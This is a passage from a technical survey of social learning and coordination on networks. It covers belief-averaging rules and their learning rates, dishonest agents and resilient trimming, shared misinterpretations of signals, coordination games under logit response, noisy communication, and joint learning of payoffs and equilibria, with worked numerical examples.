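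Oukaci and colleagues derive an upper bound on how fast agents can learn under smooth rules with curvature between −1 and 1. They imagine an agent who in each round receives only the signal, out of everyone's, that most favours the truth, and prove that no agent's belief in a false state can fall faster than the imagined agent's. On the line with one informed agent, the imagined agent uses agent 1's reading when it is a 1 and a neutral signal otherwise, so the bound is 0.7 × 0.847 = 0.593 a round.

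| Growth in log-odds per round on the line | Only agent 1 has 70% readings | All three have them |
|---|---|---|
| All signals pooled, Bayes' rule | 0.339 | 1.017 |
| Log-linear rule | 0.113 | 0.339 |
| Minimum rule | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Ceiling of Oukaci and colleagues | 0.593 | 0.802 |

When all three agents are informed, the ceiling is below the pooled figure, so no rule in this class can match full pooling. When only agent 1 is informed, the ceiling is well above the pooled figure and rules out very little. Oukaci and colleagues could not show that any rule reaches the ceiling, and they suspect a lower one exists.

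They also find that curvature affects how fast agents learn when they pay less and less attention to their neighbours, as long as the attention fades slowly. If everyone uses the harmonic rule, all agents learn at least as fast as the best-informed one. This is because a harmonic average of doubts leans towards the smallest. If one neighbour's doubt is a thousand times smaller than everybody else's, it dominates the average unless its weight is below about a thousandth. The gap in doubt grows exponentially while the weight shrinks slowly, so the best-informed agent's doubt comes to dominate. Under the linear rule, the least-informed agent determines the speed of learning, and a single agent who can't distinguish a false state from the truth prevents everyone from rejecting that state at an exponential rate.

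In the simulated committee, engineers can detect only technical failure, economists can detect only cost failure, and managers can detect both, but weakly. Over 300 runs, switching to the harmonic rule in period 10 reduced the remaining doubt by a growing margin, although the members received no extra evidence.

Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues argue in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026) that the rate at which doubt vanishes is a poor measure of performance. If an agent squares all its beliefs and rescales them, the rate doubles, but the state it considers most probable stays the same. By this measure, a group could outperform a Bayesian who sees every signal just by exaggerating its beliefs. The researchers propose measuring instead how often the state an agent considers most probable is the wrong one.

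For two states and normally distributed signals, they calculate how many more mistakes a log-linear agent makes than a Bayesian with all the data. In the long run, the ratio of the agent's mistakes to the Bayesian's approaches a constant that depends on the agent's position. In their example of ten agents with doubly stochastic weights, this ratio is about 1.04 for a central agent and 1.47 for a peripheral one. On the line, if agent 1's signals were normally distributed with a KL divergence of 0.339, the formula would imply that agent 2 makes as many mistakes as the Bayesian and the end agents make about 16% more.

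Starting beliefs can raise the error rate more than agents' positions in the network do. Suppose one state is true 65% of the time, and all ten agents know this and start at 0.65. Averaging divides the evidence by ten but leaves the starting belief at full strength, so the starting belief counts ten times too much. This raises the error rate by a further factor of about eight. Scala and colleagues show that the agents can avoid this increase by starting at about 0.515 instead.

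In simulations with three states, the linear rule made far more mistakes than the log-linear rule. The minimum rule also made more, despite learning faster. On a star-shaped network where only the central agent has useful signals, the centre performed optimally under the minimum rule but the agents around it did not. For agents who must choose between a few options, the number of mistakes is a better measure than the speed of learning. In the running game, agents play a number close to their belief, so their confidence also matters.

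All these agents can see their neighbours' beliefs. In *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025), agents see only the action each neighbour took in the previous round. Each state has one best action, and any other choice is a mistake. The slowest learner's error rate can fall no faster than a limit that depends only on how informative individual signals are. Adding agents, redesigning the network or changing the strategies does not raise this limit, whereas the speed of learning from pooled independent signals rises in proportion to the number of agents.

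The limit comes from a conflict between choosing correctly and revealing information to others. To be wrong very rarely, an agent has to go along with neighbours who all choose the same action, even when its own signals point elsewhere. But then others can't learn anything about those signals from its action, and if everyone behaves this way, the group can get stuck on the wrong action. Brandl proves the limit for any strategies, so it applies both to rational agents and to those who follow rules of thumb.

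### Agents who stop listening

The guarantees so far assume that the weights on neighbours stay the same. People may listen less to their neighbours as they become surer of themselves, and Molavi and colleagues show how quickly the weights can fall without preventing learning.

Suppose that everyone can hear everyone, and that in round *t* the weight on each neighbour is proportional to 1/*t*^α. An agent without useful signals depends on an informed neighbour whose log-odds grow in proportion to *t*, so its own log-odds grow by about *t* × 1/*t*^α = *t*^(1−α) in round *t*. These gains add up without limit if α is below 2, so the agent learns, but they add up to a finite amount if α is above 2, and the agent stays uncertain forever. With α between 1 and 2, its log-odds grow like *t*^(2−α), so at α = 1.5 they grow only with the square root of time.

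On the line, evidence from agent 1 needs two steps to reach agent 3. Agent 2's log-odds grow like *t*^(2−α), so agent 3 gains about *t*^(2−2α) in round *t*, and the sum of these gains is finite when α exceeds 1.5. Molavi and colleagues prove that in general learning can fail when α exceeds 1 + 1/δ, where δ is the greatest distance between any two agents. If attention fades more slowly than 1/*t*, agents learn on every strongly connected network, under both the linear and the log-linear rule. An agent who stops listening too soon also hurts the agents who rely on it to relay information.

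### Over-reaction, under-reaction and curvature

The weights in these rules sum to one, so an agent whose neighbours all hold the same belief adopts that belief. Molavi and colleagues call this property unanimity and show that learning fails without it.

Unanimity undercounts separate evidence, but agents who correct for this with weights that sum to more than one count the same old evidence again in every round. Suppose three agents always see the same reading, and so always agree, and their weights on log-odds sum to 1.2. In each round, their shared log-odds *x* of state 1 become 1.2*x* plus the new evidence. If state 1 is true and the first four readings are all 0, which happens with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, *x* falls to −4.55. In the next round, the extra weight subtracts 0.91, while a reading of 1 adds only 0.847. Even an endless run of 1s can't correct their belief, and they become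 certain of the false state.

Now suppose the weights sum to 0.8. The agents forget a fifth of what they know each round, so a reading from ten rounds ago counts for only 11% of its original value. Their log-odds average 0.339 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 1.69, a belief of about 0.84, and can never exceed 4.24, a belief of 0.986. Their beliefs never settle. Molavi and colleagues prove, for a broad class of rules that includes the linear and log-linear ones, that over-reaction has a positive probability of making all agents certain of a false state, and that under-reaction always leaves them in doubt.

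A rule can satisfy unanimity and still fail if its curvature is outside the range from −1 to 1. Suppose that three agents all hear each other and weight everyone equally, and that only agent 1 gets informative readings, which match the true state 70% of the time. State 1 is true, and all three agents share a tiny doubt *d*, the probability they give to state 0. A reading of 1 lowers agent 1's doubt to 3/7 of *d*, and a reading of 0 raises it to 7/3 of *d*. The other two agents' doubts stay at *d*. Under the linear rule, the new shared doubt is 0.81*d* after a 1 and 1.44*d* after a 0. Since 1s are more common, log-odds on the truth rise by 0.038 a round on average.

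A power mean with curvature 2 gives more weight to the larger doubts. The factors become 0.85 and 1.58, and the log-odds now fall by 0.025 a round on average, so the doubt grows back whenever it gets small. The same calculation can start from a group that is almost sure of the false state:

| Curvature of the rule | Average change in log-odds on the truth, group almost sure of the truth | The same, group almost sure of the false state |
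|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.025 | +0.270 |
| 1 (linear) | +0.038 | +0.194 |
| 0 (log-linear) | +0.113 | +0.113 |
| −1 (harmonic) | +0.194 | +0.038 |
| −2 | +0.270 | −0.025 |

With curvature 2, the agents move away from certainty in either direction and never settle on a state. With curvature −2, a group that is nearly certain of the false state tends to become more certain, so an unlucky start can leave it permanently wrong. The three rules in between always drift towards the truth.

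The limits of 1 and −1 come from a property of likelihoods. When state 1 is true, a reading multiplies the doubt by 3/7 with probability 0.7 and by 7/3 with probability 0.3, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The same is true of any informative signal. Under the linear rule, a tiny shared doubt therefore stays the same on average, but because it fluctuates, its logarithm falls on average. When curvature exceeds 1, larger doubts count for more and learning is no longer guaranteed. Learning does not always fail in this case, and Molavi and colleagues prove only that it fails for some networks, signals and rules.

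Oukaci and colleagues extend the positive result to groups whose members use different rules and change them over time. Everyone still learns the truth if each rule satisfies unanimity and has curvature between −1 and 1, attention to neighbours does not fade too fast, and the network stays the same. The proof also assumes that different agents' signals are independent, although real people often get their information from the same few sources. The authors think the proof could do without this assumption.

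### One signal each

The results above need a steady supply of new signals, which DeGroot's original model does not have. A small group whose members get one signal each cannot be sure of the truth, however long they talk. They may also weight those signals badly. With influence weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on the line, starting beliefs of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7 average to 0.5, so the middle agent's signal of 0 cancels the signals of 1 at the two ends.

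According to Jadbabaie and colleagues, Golub and Jackson (2010) show in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that the consensus of a growing society converges to the truth provided that no agents have too much influence.

Suppose Eksin and Ribeiro's fifty robots, whose readings are typically 20 degrees off, only average those readings. If all have equal influence, their errors mostly cancel and the consensus is typically off by 20 ÷ √50 ≈ 2.8 degrees. If one robot has half of the influence and the others share the rest equally, the consensus is typically off by about 10 degrees. Adding robots would not reduce this below 10 degrees, because that robot's error alone contributes that much.

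The main difference from the case of continuing signals is that, when each agent receives only one signal, no later information corrects an influential agent's error. With continuing signals, an influential but ignorant agent slows learning but cannot prevent it.

Bala and Goyal (1998) find a similar danger in *Learning from Neighbours*, even though their agents act repeatedly. Each agent chooses between options of uncertain quality and sees the results of its own and its neighbours' choices. In their best-known example, infinitely many agents are arranged on a line, and each observes the agents next to it and a small "royal family". If the better option is new and the royals have bad luck with it at the start, everybody sees the bad results and may abandon it. Nobody then produces the evidence that would correct the mistake, because signals here depend on what agents choose. If agents observe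 only those next to them, the new option will do well early on somewhere along the infinite line, and it can spread from there.

The number of people who try something matters less than the number of separate sources of evidence the others draw on. In Bala and Goyal's model, a few shared observations can outweigh any number of private ones.

### False reports

The discussion so far has assumed that all agents report their beliefs honestly. A single Byzantine agent, one that may send any message, can make the averaging rules fail.

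On the line with doubly stochastic weights, suppose that state 1 is true and agent 1 keeps getting its 70% readings, but agent 3 ignores everyone and always reports a belief of 0.007 in state 1, which is log-odds of −5. Setting the average change in log-odds to zero gives long-run average log-odds of −2.97 for agent 1 and −3.98 for agent 2, which correspond to beliefs of about 0.05 and 0.02. Agent 1 is nearly sure of the wrong state even though it receives good evidence in every round. If agent 3 always reported 0.12 instead, agent 1 would hover around even odds. A constant report of 0.5 would still hold agent 1 at around 0.88 and stop it from ever becoming certain, much as agent 2 does in the 2012 counterexample.

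The minimum rule is even more vulnerable to lying. A liar who reports a tiny probability for the true state doesn't need any influence, because neighbours adopt the lowest figure regardless of who reports it.

To deal with this, Mitra and colleagues propose a resilient variant that discards extreme reports. An agent that expects at most *f* liars among its neighbours drops the *f* highest and the *f* lowest reports for each state before taking the minimum. For example, if four neighbours report 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.001 for the true state and *f* is 1, the agent drops 0.90 and 0.001, and the lowest remaining report is 0.80. If a liar's report is not dropped, it falls between two honest reports and can do little harm.

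This protection requires more of the network and of the signals. An agent who drops the highest and lowest reports needs at least three neighbours to have any reports left, and on the line nobody has more than two. Trimming can also remove honest reports, because if only one agent can rule out a false state, its neighbours discard its low figure for that state as an outlier, along with the lies. Several agents must therefore be able to rule out each false state, and they must be well connected to the other agents, so that some of their reports remain after trimming.

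### Misread signals

Honest agents can also mislead each other if they misunderstand what their signals mean. The theorems assume that each agent knows how likely every signal is in every state. Without that knowledge, the group may have no correct interpretation to settle on. If agents use the log-linear rule and keep their interpretations fixed, they then converge on the state that best fits everyone's data on average. This average uses each agent's own interpretation to measure fit and weights each agent by its influence.

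Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study agents who share their interpretations of signals as well as their beliefs. An agent's interpretation is the distribution of signals it expects in each state. In each round, agents take separate log-linear averages of their neighbours' interpretations and beliefs, then apply Bayes' rule to their own signal using the new interpretation. A neighbour can influence an agent's interpretation and belief to different degrees, since people may adopt someone's way of reading the news without sharing their conclusions.

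Agents' interpretations of evidence quickly converge to a common one, which is closest to those of the agents who most influence how others interpret it. Their beliefs then converge on the state that best explains the whole group's data under that interpretation, with more weight on data from agents who have more influence over beliefs.

In their example, two communities try to work out whether a vaccine is effective by watching who becomes severely ill. In both, 70% of people have had the vaccine. In community 1, 30% of severe cases are among the unvaccinated, which is just their share of the population, so the vaccine is not working there. In community 2, the figure is 70%, so it is. The communities also expect different things:

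| Expected share of severe cases among the unvaccinated | If the vaccine is effective | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Community 2 | 95% | 20% |
| Common interpretation after sharing | 94% | 21% |

Community 2 thinks an effective vaccine should be almost perfect. This community has 90% of the influence over interpretations, so the common interpretation ends up close to its own. It also has 5/8 of the influence over beliefs.

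If the communities share only beliefs, both eventually conclude that the vaccine is effective, though the evidence favors that conclusion by only about 0.03 in log-odds per round. If they also share interpretations, both conclude that it is ineffective, and about ten times faster. This happens because community 2 persuades community 1 to expect a nearly perfect vaccine. Under this stricter standard, community 1's data count against the vaccine by about 1.34 per round, up from 0.339 under its original standard, which is enough to change what both communities conclude. Community 2, the more influential of the two, therefore reaches the opposite of the conclusion it would have reached alone.

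When a single state is true, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides find that the effect of sharing interpretations depends on how well the agents initially understand their data. If all of them interpret the true state correctly, sharing cannot improve the outcome. It can make the outcome worse when agents see different kinds of data, because an average of several correct descriptions of different data may not describe any of them. If some agents misread their signals, sharing can correct them or mislead everyone, depending on whether the most influential interpretation is accurate.

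The model assumes that people revise their interpretations only by talking to each other, never by checking them against what they see. In reality, a community that expected 94% of severe cases to be among the unvaccinated but kept seeing 30% might eventually question its expectation.

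## Averaging neighbours' actions in a coordination game

People average actions as well as beliefs. Golub and Jackson (2008) give the example of dialects in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*. Each person speaks a dialect on a scale from 0 to 1, and talking to someone lowers a person's payoff by the squared distance between their dialects. Any dialect will do as long as the people one talks to share it, and there is no unknown fact to learn.

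### Averaging as a best response

Suppose that playing *x* costs agent *i*

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (*x* − *x*ⱼ)²,

where *x*ⱼ is agent *j*'s action in the previous round and the sum runs over agent *i* and its neighbours. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (*x* − *x*ⱼ) = 0. The weights sum to one, so the best response is

*x* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ.

Averaging neighbours' actions is DeGroot's rule with actions in place of beliefs. *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (Golub and Jackson, 2011) studies the rule for both beliefs and actions. In the game, the agents are myopic: they respond to the last round's actions as if the others would repeat them.

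The term for agent *i* itself is a penalty for departing from its own last action, such as the effort of changing a habit. Golub and Jackson leave it out of their game. It doesn't affect which profiles are equilibria, because the penalty is zero once an agent stops moving, but it can determine whether agents reach an equilibrium. On the line of three agents without this term, agents 1 and 3 copy agent 2's last action, and agent 2 plays the average of theirs. From starting actions (1, 0, 0), play goes to (0, ½, 0), then to (½, 0, ½), and alternates between these two profiles forever. Golub and Jackson state that play converges on every connected network, but this example shows that they need a further condition. It is enough that one agent puts some weight on its own last action.

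### Every common action is an equilibrium

In equilibrium, each agent plays the weighted average of its neighbours' actions. If an agent plays the highest action in the network, *h*, its neighbours must all play *h* too, because their average is *h* and none of them plays more than *h*. The same argument applies to their neighbours. In a strongly connected network, repeating it covers every agent, so all agents play *h*.

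Conversely, if everyone plays the same number, all costs are zero and nobody can do better. So every number between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium, and there are no others.

Without strong connectivity, agents can play different actions in equilibrium. If agents 1 and 3 on the line watch nobody, and agent 2 watches both, then (1, ½, 0) is an equilibrium.

The game in the running example has only one equilibrium because its agents also want to match the state. Without that motive, the matrix of slope changes has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. Its smallest eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0, so the game is no longer strongly monotone. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to all agents changing their actions by the same amount, which leaves everyone's payoff unchanged.

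Even a small weight on the state restores the single equilibrium, in which every agent's action equals their shared belief. Golub and Jackson also consider a variant in which each agent keeps some weight on its own starting action. The agents then don't reach a common action, just as they don't in the running game when their beliefs differ.

### How influence picks the action

As with beliefs, the agents settle on the influence-weighted average of their starting actions. Here is how play develops on the line from (1, 0, 0) under the two weight matrices used earlier:

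| Round | Doubly stochastic weights | Rows (½, ½, 0), (¼, ½, ¼), (0, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.481, 0.333, 0.185 | 0.313, 0.25, 0.188 |
| Limit | 1/3 for everyone | 1/4 for everyone |

The two limits are agent 1's influence weights. If agent 2 started at 1 instead, the limits would be 1/3 and 1/2. If all agents weight themselves and their neighbours equally, each agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it averages over, which is 2, 3 and 2 for agents 1, 2 and 3. Play starting from (1, 0, 0) then settles at 2/7.

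In this coordination game, every agent has zero cost at every equilibrium, so no equilibrium is wrong, and influence only determines which one the group reaches. When agents average beliefs instead, uneven influence can lead the group to a wrong answer.

How long agreement takes depends on homophily, the tendency to link with people like oneself. Golub and Jackson study large random networks made up of several groups. They show that the time needed to get very close to consensus is roughly

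log(number of agents) ÷ log(1/*h*),

to within a factor of two. With two groups of equal size, *h* is the share of an agent's links that stay inside its group minus the share that cross over. If nine links in ten stay inside, *h* is 0.8, and a thousand agents need about 31 rounds. If only six in ten do, *h* is 0.2 and they need about four.

Giving everyone twice as many links in the same proportions does not help, because each agent still puts only a tenth of its weight on the other group. In the 2008 version, Golub and Jackson also compared their predictions with more than eighty high-school friendship networks and found a good fit.

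### Two actions and cohesive groups

Groups with few links between them are slow to agree when actions can take any value, and they may never agree when there are only two actions.

In a network of two four-agent clusters, everyone is linked to everyone else in their cluster, and a single link joins one member of the left cluster to one member of the right. The left cluster starts at 1 and the right at 0. If all agents play the average of their own and their neighbours' last actions, they drift towards ½, and all eight are within 0.05 of it after 27 rounds.

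In *Contagion* (Morris, 2000), the only actions are 0 and 1, and an agent must use the same one with all its neighbours, as if choosing between two incompatible messaging apps. Two neighbours who both choose 1 get 1 − *q* each, two who both choose 0 get *q* each, and a mismatched pair get nothing. Action 1 is then a best response when at least a share *q* of an agent's neighbours play it. The better action 1 is relative to action 0, the smaller this share is.

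Morris calls a group *p*-cohesive if every member has at least a share *p* of its neighbours inside the group. Each of the two clusters is ¾-cohesive, because the agent with the outside link has three neighbours inside and one outside. The left cluster keeps playing 1 as long as *q* is at most ¾, and the right cluster keeps playing 0 as long as *q* is above ¼. Between these values, both actions persist and the split is a Nash equilibrium. If *q* is ¼ or less, the right cluster's linked agent switches to 1 because one of its four neighbours plays 1. The other three then each have one neighbour in three playing 1, so they switch too.

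Morris mainly studies the opposite problem of when an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. The largest *q* for which this can happen is the contagion threshold. On an infinite line where each player has two neighbours, the threshold is ½. Two adjacent players who choose 1 convert the players on either side, who convert the next two, and so on. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, the threshold is only ¼. A player next to a straight border between the two actions has three of its four neighbours on its own side, so each half of the grid is as cohesive as the clusters above. If players also interact with their diagonal neighbours, the threshold rises to 3/8.

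The threshold is never above ½. To see why, suppose that the starting group always plays 1 and that other players switch one at a time. If *q* is above ½, anyone who switches to 1 has more neighbours playing 1 than 0, so each switch reduces the number of links between players taking different actions. A finite group starts with finitely many of these links, so the spreading must stop.

Morris shows that the threshold gets close to ½ when two conditions hold. First, players' neighbours tend to be each other's neighbours, so the number of people within a given number of steps grows slowly as the steps increase. Second, players far from the starting group all have about the same share of their neighbours closer to it. An action that needs support from several neighbours spreads better where friends have friends in common, whereas news that people pass on after hearing it once spreads fastest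 through links to new people.

Cohesive groups are also an obstacle when agents don't care about matching and only want to learn from what others do. In *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks*, Mueller-Frank and Neri (2021) study agents who each receive one private signal, choose one of two actions, and keep revising their choice as they see their neighbours' latest actions. They focus on a rule that treats each observed action as if it reflected only that neighbour's private signal. In many settings, agents following this rule choose an action when a large enough share of their neighbourhood chose it, much as in Morris's game.

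Suppose the best action is the one most agents chose at first. Five agents in one tight cluster start with 1, and four in another start with 0. Action 1 is best, but if only one link joins the clusters, the second cluster never learns this, because its linked agent sees four choices of 0, including its own, and one choice of 1.

Mueller-Frank and Neri define learning as everyone ending up with the action that is best given all the first choices, whatever those choices were. They prove that no fixed rule based only on the neighbourhood's latest actions can achieve this on every connected network, unless a single choice of one of the actions is enough to determine which action is best. This would be the case for inspectors looking for a crack in a bridge, where one sighting outweighs any number of clean reports. In the other settings where the rule depends on the shares of the neighbourhood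 choosing each action, learning fails on every network in which two agents are more than four steps apart. An agent who is the only one in its neighbourhood to choose the better action may give it up before influencing anyone, and its evidence is then lost.

This standard is strict because one bad pattern of first choices counts as failure. Mueller-Frank and Neri note that Feldman and colleagues (2014) found that agents in large, sparse networks usually reach the right answer when they copy the local majority one at a time.

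Learning becomes possible if the rule can change over time and depend on the whole network, and if at least log₂ *n* + 1 of the *n* agents, or eleven of a thousand, are all linked to each other. These agents can use their actions as a shared memory. Eleven agents with two actions each can form 2,048 patterns, enough to record how many of the thousand initially chose 1.

### Mistakes and equilibrium selection

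Agents who always best-respond can stay split forever. Occasional mistakes prevent this and also affect which equilibrium a group plays most of the time.

*Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies a stag hunt, a game in which a joint task pays off only if others help. An agent who joins the task gets 1 − θ for each neighbour who also joins and −θ for each who doesn't, where θ is the difficulty of the task. An agent who stays out gets zero. If θ is between 0 and 1, everyone joining and everyone staying out are both Nash equilibria. Joining is a best response when at least a share θ of neighbours join, so θ corresponds to Morris's *q*.

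Everyone joining is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives all agents more than the other equilibrium does. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for an agent who thinks a neighbour is equally likely to join or stay out. For that agent, the expected payoff from joining is ½ − θ, so everyone joining is risk-dominant only if θ is below ½. For harder tasks, everyone staying out is risk-dominant, even though everyone joining is still payoff-dominant.

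Under logit response, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action after seeing what its neighbours are doing. If joining would pay *U*, the agent joins with probability

e^(β*U*) ÷ (1 + e^(β*U*)).

β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent chooses each action with equal probability, and as β grows its choice approaches a best response. For any β > 0, the agent is less likely to make a mistake that loses more payoff.

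The game has a potential function, a single number Φ for each profile that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Here it is

Φ = (links between two joiners) − θ × (total number of neighbours of all joiners, counted separately for each joiner).

When an agent joins, the first term rises by the number of its neighbours who have already joined, and the second rises by θ times its total number of neighbours. The difference between these increases is the agent's payoff from joining.

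In the long run, the probability of each profile is proportional to e^(βΦ). If two profiles differ in only one agent's action, the chance of moving from the first to the second, divided by the chance of moving back, is e^(β × the agent's gain from the move), and that gain equals the change in Φ. With these probabilities, the agents move between the two profiles equally often in each direction, so the distribution does not change.

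For two linked agents, Φ is 1 − 2θ if both join, −θ if one joins and 0 if neither does. This gives the following long-run probabilities:

| Difficulty θ | Rationality β | Both join | Only one joins | Neither joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 98% | under 1% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 25% | 7% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 12% | under 1% | 88% |

At a difficulty of θ = 0.6, each agent would get 0.4 if both joined, yet they mostly stay out, and more so as they become more rational. On any network, the potential is (1 − 2θ) × the number of links when everyone joins and zero when everyone stays out. Wang and colleagues prove that one of these two profiles always has the highest potential. As β grows, logit response therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it gives agents the higher payoff.

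Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate with bounded rationality*, state that these two profiles are the only equilibria in which agents do not randomise, but their proof shows only that one of them has the highest potential. Networks with cohesive groups can have other such equilibria. In the example with two clusters of four, if θ is 0.3, the potential is 5.2 when everyone joins, 2.1 when only the left cluster joins and 0 when nobody does. The split profile is still an equilibrium because no agent gains by changing its action alone.

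Under logit response, this split does not last. The linked agent on the right loses only 0.2 by joining, so even at β = 10 it joins in 12% of its revisions. While it stays in, each of the other three gains 0.1 by joining.

### Connectivity and limited rationality

Most work on logit response lets β grow without limit. Wang and colleagues instead fix β and examine how the network affects the chance that everyone plays the risk-dominant equilibrium. They prove that each added link raises this chance. If every agent has *K* neighbours and there are *N* agents, the chance is at least

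(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β*K*|½ − θ|)))^*N*.

Agents with more neighbours can therefore be less rational and still coordinate. Wang and colleagues give an example with 14 agents and a difficulty of 0.3. For a 90% chance that everyone joins, the formula gives a sufficient β of 12.2 on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, and 1.9 if all agents are linked to each other. Adding up the probabilities of all profiles shows that the agents need a β of only about 3.7 on the ring and 0.54 when all are linked.

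Much of this advantage arises because an agent's payoff is the sum over its neighbours. An agent with 13 neighbours therefore loses 6.5 times as much by wrongly staying out as an agent with two, and makes the mistake less often. If payoffs were averages over neighbours instead, the required β would be almost the same on the ring (7.3) as with all agents linked (7.0).

More links can change which equilibrium the agents play. In *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2023), an agent divides its effort among its neighbours, but its share of the difficulty grows with their number. The outcome in which everyone joins then has the highest potential only if θ is below *N*/(2*K*). With 14 agents and a θ of 2 on this model's scale, the agents tend to join if each has three neighbours and to stay out if each has four.

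The long-run probabilities also don't measure how long the agents take to reach them, which can matter more than the probabilities themselves. Suppose the 14 agents all start by staying out, with θ = 0.3 and β = 2. If everyone is linked, in the long run they will almost always all be joining. But joining is only worthwhile once at least four others have joined, and getting past that point takes about two million revisions on average. On the ring, one joining neighbour is enough to make joining worthwhile, and when everyone is out, the next agent to revise joins 23% of the time. Agents on the ring therefore leave the bad equilibrium quickly, although they coordinate less precisely afterwards. In the long run about 87% of them are joining at any given moment, and all 14 are joining 28% of the time. Morris's thresholds show that the line has the same advantage in a game without mistakes.

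For a fixed number of links, Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same number of neighbours. They prove that this gives the best odds when β is small, and also when the network is very large and no agent has too many links. In other cases, they prove only that it maximises a lower bound on the odds. Such a network also did best in their comparison of networks with 14 agents and 42 links.

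### Noisy links

All these agents see their neighbours' actions correctly. In *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026), each message between neighbours may arrive wrong or not at all. Agents again use logit response, but in a simpler game where they get one point for each neighbour whose action matches their own. Everyone playing 0 and everyone playing 1 are therefore equally good.

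Suppose first that agents can average over many messages before each decision. If each message is flipped with probability *p*, a neighbour who plays 1 appears to play 1 in a fraction 1 − *p* of messages and 0 in the rest. The apparent advantage of matching that neighbour shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2*p*. If messages are instead lost with probability ε, the advantage shrinks to 1 − ε. Akyol and Vasconcelos prove that the agents then behave as they would with perfect links and a β multiplied by the corresponding factor. A 10% chance of a flipped message therefore does as much harm as a 20% chance of a lost one.

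On a ring of 100 agents with β = 2, for example, about 88 of the 100 links connect agents who choose the same action if messages are perfect. If 20% of messages are flipped, the effective β drops to 1.2 and the number of such links falls to about 77.

Agents who act on a single message per neighbour do worse. Consider an agent with one neighbour, who plays 1, and a 20% chance of a flipped message:

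| Rationality β | Chance of matching after averaging many messages | Chance of matching after one message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 77% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 80% |

An agent who sees one message can't match more than 80% of the time, however rational it is, because it follows wrong messages too. Akyol and Vasconcelos found the same pattern in simulations of 100 agents on a ring, a grid, a random network and a star. At β = 0.5, agents who averaged their neighbours' actions coordinated about as well as the others. At β = 2, they did better on every network, and their results varied less from run to run.

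In the simulations, five to ten messages per neighbour gave most of the improvement. Averaging still leaves β reduced by the same factor, however many messages arrive. An agent who instead takes a majority vote among the messages can also remove this reduction. With five messages and a 20% chance that each is flipped, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time, which raises the factor from 0.6 to 0.88.

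## Learning an unknown payoff and the equilibrium together

In the coordination games of Golub and Jackson, Morris, and Wang and colleagues, agents know their own payoffs. In most of the learning models, signals are equally informative whatever the agents do. The stock traders have neither advantage and must learn the payoff and how to respond to each other at the same time.

Most earlier methods simplified one half of this problem. According to *Distributed Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Learning in Locally Coupled Network Games* (2022), most distributed methods for finding an equilibrium assume that every player knows its payoff function exactly. Eksin and Ribeiro study play by assuming that beliefs converge faster than a given rate. Huang and colleagues handle learning and play together and let the state affect costs in almost any way.

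### One round of play and learning

In their algorithm, every agent keeps a belief and an action. Each round has five stages:

1. All agents act at once, and everyone sees everyone's action.
2. Each agent incurs a cost, which is its true cost for those actions plus random noise. It sees only its own cost.
3. Each agent applies Bayes' rule to that cost, but first raises the likelihood of the cost in each state to a power α between 0 and 1. This is a tempered update, and α is the step size.
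4. Neighbours exchange the resulting beliefs, and each agent combines them by the log-linear rule.
5. Each agent works out its best response to the actions it has just seen, using its new belief, and moves a fraction α of the way towards it.

With two states, stages 3 and 4 together are

new log-odds = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ × (log-odds of agent *j* + α × evidence in agent *j*'s cost).

The step size shrinks from round to round. One permitted choice is α = 1/(*t* + 1) in round *t*, counting from 1.

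Two additions make the running game fit the algorithm. First, agent 1 has an extra cost equal to the state, which is 0 or 1. This cost does not depend on anyone's action, so the best responses and the equilibrium stay the same. Second, every cost includes Laplace noise of scale 0.5, which is symmetric around zero and has an average size of 0.5, with larger errors exponentially rarer.

Suppose that state 1 is true, the agents on the line use the doubly stochastic weights, and all three start with a belief of 0.5 and an action of 0.5. Each loses 0.125 for being half a unit from the state and nothing for mismatching the others. Agent 1's true cost is 1.125, whereas in state 0 it would be 0.125. If noise brings its observed cost to 0.9, the observation is 0.225 from the true cost in state 1 and 0.775 from the true cost in state 0. With Laplace noise, the evidence for state 1 in log-odds is the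 difference between these distances divided by the scale, or 0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1. Bayes' rule would raise agent 1's belief to 0.75. The tempered update halves the evidence, because α is ½ in round 1, and raises the belief to 0.63.

Agents 2 and 3 expected a cost of 0.125 in either state, so their own costs teach them nothing.

| | Log-odds after own cost | Log-odds after averaging | Belief in state 1 | Best response | New action |
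|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.55 | 0.367 | 0.591 | 0.545 | 0.523 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0.183 | 0.546 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Later costs get less weight. A cost from round 1,000 gets about a thousandth of its full weight, while the cost from round 1 permanently keeps half of its own. This is the opposite of forgetting, which would give older costs less weight, so luck in the first few rounds has a lasting effect.

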